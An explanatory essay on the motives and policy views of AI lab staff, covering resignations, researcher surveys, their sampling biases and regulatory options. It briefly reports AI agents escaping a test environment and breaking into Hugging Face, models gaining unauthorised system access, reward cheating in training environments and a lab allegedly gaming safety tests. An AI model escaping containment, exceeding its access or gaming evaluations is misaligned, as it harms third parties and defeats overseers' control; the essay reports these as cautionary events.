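# Why people work at AI labs, on safety or on building systems, and what policies they favour

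## Who works at AI labs, and what the dispute is about

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their technical staff do two broad kinds of work. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work is meant to prevent those systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse.

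Some people at AI labs, including senior ones, think AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026 he resigned publicly and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Such resignations had happened before, but the responses from two colleagues who stayed, described in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

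An engineer who believed a bridge had a ten percent chance of failing would not help build it. Yet Hubinger and Marks went on working at Anthropic, and more than 1,300 people signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development while they were employed at the labs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described facing the same difficulty. He joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and was working on its risks by 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer is that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. One can reject this for at least two reasons. It may be that nobody yet knows which choices would make the technology safe, or that somebody does but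 a company in a race cannot make them.

### What the staff do all day

Capabilities staff run the training. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Some staff build the tasks and graders, which engineers call environments, and a lab needs a great many of them. Others make training cheaper or turn the finished model into products.

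Safety work is more varied. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about better ways of training on human feedback, and 24 percent were about interpretability, which means trying to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings. Another 13 percent were about robustness, meaning good behaviour on strange inputs, and 11 percent were about tests for dangerous abilities. They found one paper on deliberately building misbehaving models to study them, and none on containing a model that its developer does not trust.

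These are shares of published papers, so they give only a rough idea of how staff spend their time. Labs keep some safety research to themselves, and the count stops in mid-2024. By August 2026 labs were routinely working on both of the neglected topics. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model trained on 80 environments that the company knew or had found to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its enclosure and attack other systems more than Anthropic's public models did. At OpenAI, automated monitors watch training runs that involve tools. When they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that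 the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches.

Much of this work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment is only part of safety, because even a perfectly aligned system would help a terrorist if the lab let him use it and had not trained it to refuse.

### Work that is both

The usual example of work that serves both purposes is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model produces several answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

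Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, because it is hard to write "be helpful and do no harm" as a formula and much easier to recognise a good answer. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the method also makes a model more likely to respond usefully to what a customer types. A more useful model sells better, and sales pay for the next, larger model. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

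Somebody who improved the method in 2022 was quite possibly doing safety work, judged by their purpose. Whether it was safety work judged by its effect depends on their counterfactual impact, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. If a rival would have found the same improvement a few months later, the harm from speeding up AI development is small, and so is the credit for making models behave better. The safety benefit may also run out, because people can rate answers only if they understand them, and they will understand less as models improve. If the method fails on much stronger systems, it will have helped to produce those systems without making them safe.

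The same ambiguity turns up in more ordinary jobs. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of its RL environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating. Fixing such an environment makes the model less dangerous and presumably also better at programming.

Employees also move between building systems and working on safety, so the number of safety staff at a lab depends a good deal on when they are counted. That spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers from training to safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving staff again in late November, when dozens of capabilities engineers had gone to safety and related teams and more than 100 other employees were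 about to follow.

### What the founders said they wanted

Concern about large-scale risk was an important motive for founding all three labs that Delaney and colleagues examined. But they left company values out of their predictions about future research, because they were unsure how those values would translate into research priorities and thought the companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

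Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build general intelligence and then use it to solve other problems, especially in science. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building such a system first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping (quoted in full in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

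Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Its stated purpose is to build systems that people can rely on and to research the opportunities and risks of AI. This rests on the race argument that a careful lab should be at the front because less careful ones would otherwise lead. Anthropic is also a very large business, and its public share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the most on record.

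### Effective altruism

Many people who worry about AI, both inside and outside the labs, came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and careers do the most good. It began around Oxford in about 2010, and its first major cause was global poverty. Some members then argued that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, deserved more attention because so much was at stake and so few people were working on it. AI became the top priority for many of them. Because the movement treats career choice as a moral question, its members have argued at length about whether someone who fears AI should work at a company that builds it.

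### What governments and companies could do

The policies in dispute run from rules that a lab sets for itself to outright prohibition. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. Voluntary company policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its models can do. The company writes the rules and can rewrite them.
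2. Transparency duties. The law obliges labs to disclose their safety practices, but does not tell them how safe a model has to be. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are of this kind.
3. Outside audits. Independent experts check what the lab claims, in some proposals from a desk inside the company, with the access of an employee.
4. Mandatory testing with power to block. A government agency, or a body that it licenses, tests models and can stop their training or release.
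5. Pacing. Developers deliberately control the speed of frontier development, short of stopping it. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs governments and rivals to agree on something they can verify.
6. A pause. Labs halt the training or deployment of more capable models for a set time, or until they meet certain conditions.
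7. A ban. The law forbids some class of system outright, with no date for lifting the prohibition.

This ranks the options by how tightly they would restrict a lab that complied, and leaves out who enforces them. A company can declare a pause and end it days later, but an audit required by law is much harder to escape. When a lab employee says he supports "a pause", it matters a lot whether he means a pause by his own employer, by all American companies, or worldwide.

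Amodei has come to favour stricter rules. He used to argue that legislation should start with transparency, which would supply the evidence for tougher rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that if powerful AI was only a year or two away, as he himself estimated, legislators would not get to the later rules in time. By November 2026 he was asking for mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a block on models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely.

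Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, followed by a hard push for an international deal to slow down. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long it will take to learn to align a system much cleverer than people. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right, a purely American slowdown could not last long enough, and China would have to join the deal.

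### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Much of what lab staff said publicly in the second half of 2026 was a reaction to events of that summer. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke out of an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, and its first account was that they had been looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had missed several warning signs beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

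The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In these incidents the models had been given internet access by mistake, and the company judged the cause to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later it also identified two alignment problems. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

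OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. On 28 August, Nolan reports, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and that most RL training had resumed. In September, another OpenAI model got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

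On 30 November Amodei delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, until January. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors do not seem to have considered the delay a disaster.

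All of these halts were partial, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. Employees who trust their management can cite the halts as proof that a lab will stop when it has to, while those who don't can point out how soon training resumed.

### Who speaks and who does not

Outsiders learn about the views of lab staff from surveys of researchers, confidential interviews, the reasons people give for joining, staying or quitting, arguments among effective altruists, signed letters, the companies' positions, and political donations and lobbying. None of these sources draws on a random sample of lab employees.

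The people who spoke in the September exchange at Anthropic may not be typical of its staff. Coxon had just resigned. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams that study how models go wrong, and if worried people seek out such jobs, their estimates of the risk will be higher than those of the company's engineers. Marks also wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. That would be important if true, but it is one manager's impression of his colleagues. On the other hand, an employee with shares in a company about to go public has a reason to keep his doubts to himself, as does anyone who hopes to be hired by a rival.

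This is selection bias, because people who speak up differ systematically from people who don't. Collecting more volunteers does not fix it. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter show that at least 1,300 people were willing to sign. They don't show what the signers' colleagues thought, and some of those colleagues may have fully agreed with the letter but kept quiet.

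## Surveys of AI researchers on risk and regulation

For most surveys of AI researchers, the organisers collect authors' email addresses from published papers and write to as many as they can. This is a cheap way to reach thousands of people who know the subject, but the results describe people who publish, mostly at universities, and only the minority of them who reply.

### Support for safety work in 2019

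Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from autumn 2019. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came three years before ChatGPT. They emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Of the researchers emailed, 524 (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions.

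In the survey, 68 percent of respondents said AI safety should be prioritised more than it is today. The survey defined safety broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". That goal is hard to oppose, since even a company that had never considered extinction would want its chatbot to follow instructions. An earlier survey, in 2016, defined safety research more narrowly, as work primarily aimed at reducing risk, and 47 percent wanted more of it. Some of the rise may come from the broader definition.

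The question closest to regulation was about pre-publication review, in which an institution seriously discusses the ethics of releasing a piece of research before publishing it. Fifty-nine percent agreed that institutions should do this, 20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat. Researchers would apply this rule to themselves, which is very different from a government agency having the power to block a model. Most respondents also favoured openness, but less strongly for the things a malicious user would need. Eighty-four percent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought the same of the trained model.

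In a survey, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Probably fewer would do so, since a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything.

### The AI Impacts series

The best-known survey estimates of extinction risk from AI come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey: 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The organisers collected the latest answers in December 2024, well before the incidents of summer 2026, but published them only in September 2026.

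Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the latest round. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. They got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

The main question is how likely respondents think it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. In 2024 the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question combined in 2024, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent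 or more.

Researchers' fear may have grown only slightly over the year, even though the median doubled from 5 to 10 percent. The mean hardly moved, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can make the median jump that far. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 2024 figure of 51 percent is at the top of that range.

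The question covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so a respondent who answers 10 percent may think extinction is much less likely.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 round used four versions of the question, with every respondent who finished the survey answering two, and that all four got similar answers. This is a good reply to concerns about the exact wording, but all four versions ask for the probability of a disaster, and someone who had never considered the matter may feel that it would be impolite to answer zero.

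There is other evidence that researchers don't hold their forecasts firmly. As a group, the 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. These can't both be right, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The gap predates the 2024 survey, and Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, conceded that the headline date was biased because it left out the question about jobs.

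Respondents disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 percent. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety.

### What worries researchers most

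In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey. The response rate was 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 of their responses. Among these 4,260 respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and 23 percent in industry or the public sector.

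O'Donovan and colleagues included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by topic, assigning up to three topics to each. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and jobs at 7.1. Existential risk was at 3.4 percent, which they see as a correction to the prominence of extinction in public debate.

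That figure depends a good deal on how one draws the categories. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) separately from existential risk. Together, the five topics come to 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fall under two topics. This is still a minority, but about as large as the group worried about malicious use.

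Strictly speaking, this is compatible with a median estimate of 10 percent for extinction or something similar. The two surveys had different respondents, and people can worry most about the harms they see every week while giving some chance to a much worse one. But 10 percent is a very high chance of such an outcome, and most people who sincerely believed it would put it ahead of fake news. Perhaps respondents expect the disaster long after their own deaths, since the main AI Impacts question sets no date, or perhaps they produced the number for the survey and then forgot it. Both surveys probably reflect something true about AI researchers, who accept the possibility of catastrophe when asked but don't think about it very much otherwise.

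The researchers viewed AI more favourably than the public did. Among the researchers, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57 percent in a 2023 survey of the British public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks were greater, against 28 percent of the public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries, but those in Britain answered much like the rest.

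Industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7 percent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry. Similar shares of both groups, 47 percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers, said that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work.

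### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey for which Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here AGI means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

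| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
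| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers' answers differ widely from everyone else's, while academics and industry professionals gave similar answers. But the groups are very small. Field's percentages and averages are consistent with about 14 industry respondents and seven or eight safety researchers. A two-point difference between safety researchers and the rest is unlikely to be chance, but a 0.3-point difference between academics and industry professionals easily could be. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey.

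Industry professionals were the most likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated and the least likely to think safety work is a waste of time. An engineer with customers may take safety work to mean making the product work as intended rather than preventing catastrophe, which would make the two views consistent. Across all groups, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

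Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals, also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

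Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. That may be so, but the same correlation would appear if worried people had read the arguments because they were worried. A researcher who thinks that talk of extinction is silly has little reason to learn the vocabulary. A third factor could also cause both familiarity and concern. People who join a safety fellowship, for example, learn the terms there and spend their days among concerned colleagues, and a handful of them could produce much of the correlation in a sample this small.

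The correlation does not prove that knowledge causes concern. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. Applied to this result, the same reasoning would lead to the equally unsupported conclusion that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about causes because respondents were randomly assigned one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. It seems that reading a good argument does not immediately make experts worry. But only 87 people continued past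 the reading, about 22 per text, and five minutes with an essay is a poor test of what months of study would do.

### From worry to regulation

Worry about AI and support for restrictions go together in some surveys, but not all. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who knew more about safety, and those who wanted it prioritised, were significantly more likely to support pre-publication review. In Field's survey, respondents who thought nobody should ever build AGI mostly rejected the claim that we can always turn AIs off (an average of 1.8), while those who wanted AGI soon leaned towards accepting it (3.4).

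In the AI Impacts results, seeing a high risk is less strongly associated with wanting slower AI development. About half the respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, but only 34 percent preferred a slower pace. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least 17 percent of the sample gave a chance that high but did not prefer a slower pace.

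Expecting AI to become very powerful can give people more to hope for and more to fear. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think AGI is inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

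Researchers can want regulation without believing in catastrophe, and even those who consider extinction a marketing story may have strong views about copyright. Two thirds of the respondents to O'Donovan's survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. More than 65 percent wanted some limit on the use of public text and images for training.

Hardly any of these questions describe an actual law. A researcher who says slower progress would make them more optimistic may still oppose a licensing agency or a treaty with China. The most recent survey comes somewhat closer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in the first nine days of October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the pace of frontier development. It found that 39.2 percent wanted to slow down, 15.7 percent wanted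 a temporary halt, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups add up to 55 percent, compared with 34 percent who favoured a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 round. This is weak evidence of a shift, because the question was different and the sample was very small, though the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations could plausibly have changed people's minds.

### The people who did not answer

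When only about one in ten people answers a survey, the result depends heavily on whether those who answer resemble those who don't. In an invented example, organisers write to 10,000 researchers, of whom 3,000 are worried about a catastrophe and 7,000 are not. If 16 percent of the worried researchers reply and 8 percent of the others do, the organisers receive 480 replies from the first group and 560 from the second. Their response rate is 10.4 percent, which is ordinary for such surveys, but they report that 46 percent of researchers are worried when the true figure is 30 percent.

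More generally, if the true share is p and people who hold the view are k times as likely to answer as the others, the reported share is kp / (kp + 1 − p). Solving for p gives the true share implied by a reported one. The last two columns of the table show this for the real findings, with k = 2 and k = ½. They are hypothetical, since nobody has measured k.

| Finding | Reported | True share if people with this view answer twice as often | True share if they answer half as often |
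|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar (AI Impacts, 2024) | 51% | 34% | 68% |
| More safety research (AI Impacts, 2024) | 72% | 56% | 84% |
| A slower pace (AI Impacts, 2024) | 34% | 20% | 51% |
| Prioritise safety more (Zhang and colleagues) | 68% | 52% | 81% |
| Pre-publication review (Zhang and colleagues) | 59% | 42% | 74% |

The majorities for more safety work hold even with a twofold difference in either direction. The same difference would undo the majority for pre-publication review and the claim that half of all researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster.

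A twofold difference is possible when so few people reply. In the invented example it could not happen with a response rate above 65 percent, because by then every worried researcher would have answered. The direction of the difference is unclear, since worried people may be keener to answer questions about AI's long-run effects, but so may enthusiasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The 2023 AI Impacts organisers checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could look up, but those did not include the opinions of people who never replied.

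In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, who answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their average was 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Some of the gap has other causes, such as a change in the wording and the two years between the surveys. But people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample, and an email survey with a title about the future of AI may attract similar people, though to a lesser degree.

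### "Industry" is much wider than the labs

Where surveys separate industry from universities, the industry results do not necessarily reflect opinion at OpenAI or Anthropic, because industry also includes people who build fraud detectors for banks or improve the cameras on tractors. The 23 percent of O'Donovan's respondents outside universities and research organisations also include civil servants. Industry researchers were less likely than academics to answer Zhang's survey.

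Lab staff are probably even scarcer. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 AI Impacts round think frontier companies are under-represented in their sample because these companies publish less and less at the conferences whose authors were invited. Surveying recognised experts instead does not solve the problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists, and of the 227 or so who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company.

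This matters because lab staff may think differently from other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from labs and universities and found the academics more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by automating its own development. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish what lab staff as a whole think, but they are a reason not to assume that professors' answers represent them. Polls of effective altruists are no substitute either. It would be more direct to ask lab employees in confidence.

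## What lab employees say when asked in confidence

Lab employees have had good reasons to keep quiet in public. OpenAI used to press departing staff to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount that OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements when this came out in May 2024. Employees can speak more easily when they are anonymous, but others then have more trouble telling who is speaking and how many colleagues agree.

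### Fifty things a lab should do

In April and May 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, invited 92 experts to say what labs should do to keep their systems safe. Fifty-one replied, 25 of them from labs. The organisers collected names and opinions in separate questionnaires to keep the answers anonymous. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

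*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) found that respondents agreed with nearly all the practices it asked about. The average rating was 1.39 on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and only 4.5 percent of ratings expressed disagreement. Ninety-eight percent agreed that labs should assess the risks of a powerful model before deploying it, test it for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors to examine it, pay other outsiders to try to break it, and restrict how people use it.

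Some of this agreement comes from the wording of the statements, which Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues give in full in *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*. One statement was that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Someone who thinks today's models are already that dangerous can strongly agree with this, and so can someone who expects no model to be that dangerous for decades. The organisers suspected that the abstract phrasing had raised agreement, but they saw this as an advantage because others could work out the details later.

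Lab staff were on average the most favourable group, though not on every practice:

| Practice (average rating, −2 to 2) | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Tell a government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Tell the people whom a model will harm before deploying it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
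| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Lab staff were also less supportive of pausing when a model turns out to be sufficiently dangerous (1.4, compared with 1.9 for everyone else). But none of the differences on single practices was statistically significant, and the statement about governments did not specify which government body a lab should tell. The answers are therefore weak evidence that lab staff support safety measures only if the state stays out and the work continues.

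The difference in the overall averages was statistically significant, but the test treated each rating as a separate observation, so 25 people answering about 45 questions each counted as roughly 1,100 data points. Someone who likes audits will probably like outside testing too, so the evidence that lab staff are more favourable is much weaker than the test makes it look.

The lab respondents were not typical employees either, because the organisers chose people for their record in safety and governance, and mostly people they already knew of. Of the 33 participants who let Schuett and colleagues name them, 12 gave a lab as their employer, and 11 of those worked at Google DeepMind. The survey is reasonable evidence that safety and governance specialists inside labs wanted much the same things as specialists outside in 2023, but it provides hardly any evidence about the engineers who train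 the models.

### What insiders told the State Department's consultants

Insiders were more specific and more pessimistic when they talked to Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm that the US State Department commissioned in November 2022 to report on AI risk. Gladstone consulted more than 200 people over thirteen months. According to *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), these included government officials, cloud companies, safety organisations and security experts, as well as "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. Only some of the 200 were therefore insiders, and the report's executive summary does not give a separate count for them.

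TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* includes some of what the insiders said. One person said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said their lab expected to build general AI soon but had no adequate means of containing it. Many technical staff privately thought their lab's security was too weak to stop a determined, skilled thief from stealing its models. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed the lab was gaming its safety tests, which can be done by training a model to pass questions the lab knows in advance.

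These are serious accusations, but TIME's readers could not check them because Gladstone withheld the names of the people and the labs. At least one became more believable in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped. That was roughly the kind of failure the second insider had worried about, though that insider may have worked at another lab.

Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone, told TIME that many of these people had considered going public but feared losing their influence over later decisions. If so, public statements leave out some of the most worried employees, who keep quiet because they think they can do more good by staying. He also said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. As with the researchers Field surveyed, they may have been concerned before they learned much about the risks.

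Harris and colleagues recommended strict rules: controls on the supply of advanced chips and other inputs, a new federal agency with the power to license AI development, criminal as well as civil liability, and eventually an international agency to check compliance. Gladstone AI says in a press release that its founders were sceptical of regulating frontier labs until the insiders changed their minds. But the insiders did not necessarily want the rules Gladstone went on to propose. An engineer who complains to a consultant about poor security may only want his employer to improve it.

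### Ethics staff without a product

Employees with worries can also try to change things from within. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) looks at how well this works for people whose job is to make their company's AI more ethical. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 of them from eight American technology companies, letting each choose how much to reveal about their company, team and role. Five of the companies mainly sold to businesses and three ran social media. The study does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any was a frontier lab.

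The interviewees had very little power. One belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no products, so it had to "go out and find the products to work with". Others looked for product teams willing to work with them, and often found them only where somebody had a personal interest in ethics and time to spare. They gave workshops and made friends to find out what the company was about to release.

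Ethics staff tended to persuade product teams when they argued that regulators would soon require a change or that it would make the product better. It was much harder to get anyone to act on a harm that neither broke a rule nor annoyed customers, which is what the title refers to.

Ahlawat and colleagues did not ask their interviewees which laws they favoured. But the findings suggest that safety-minded employees have a practical reason to support regulation, because it gives them an argument their managers have to listen to. Employees could support a law for this reason without expecting a catastrophe, or even thinking the law a good one. The reason should matter less to employees who already have real authority, such as the OpenAI staff who could pause a training run over a security alarm in 2026. Nobody in Ahlawat's study described having that kind of authority.

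### "To put myself out of a job"

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about how its AI model Claude was changing their work (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 percent more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

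Many were unsure what their careers would look like in a few years. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to end up doing everything, which would make them and many others irrelevant. Somebody who had been programming for 25 years called it the end of an era. Others were enjoying themselves. One of them had thought they loved writing code but found that they only loved what the code did.

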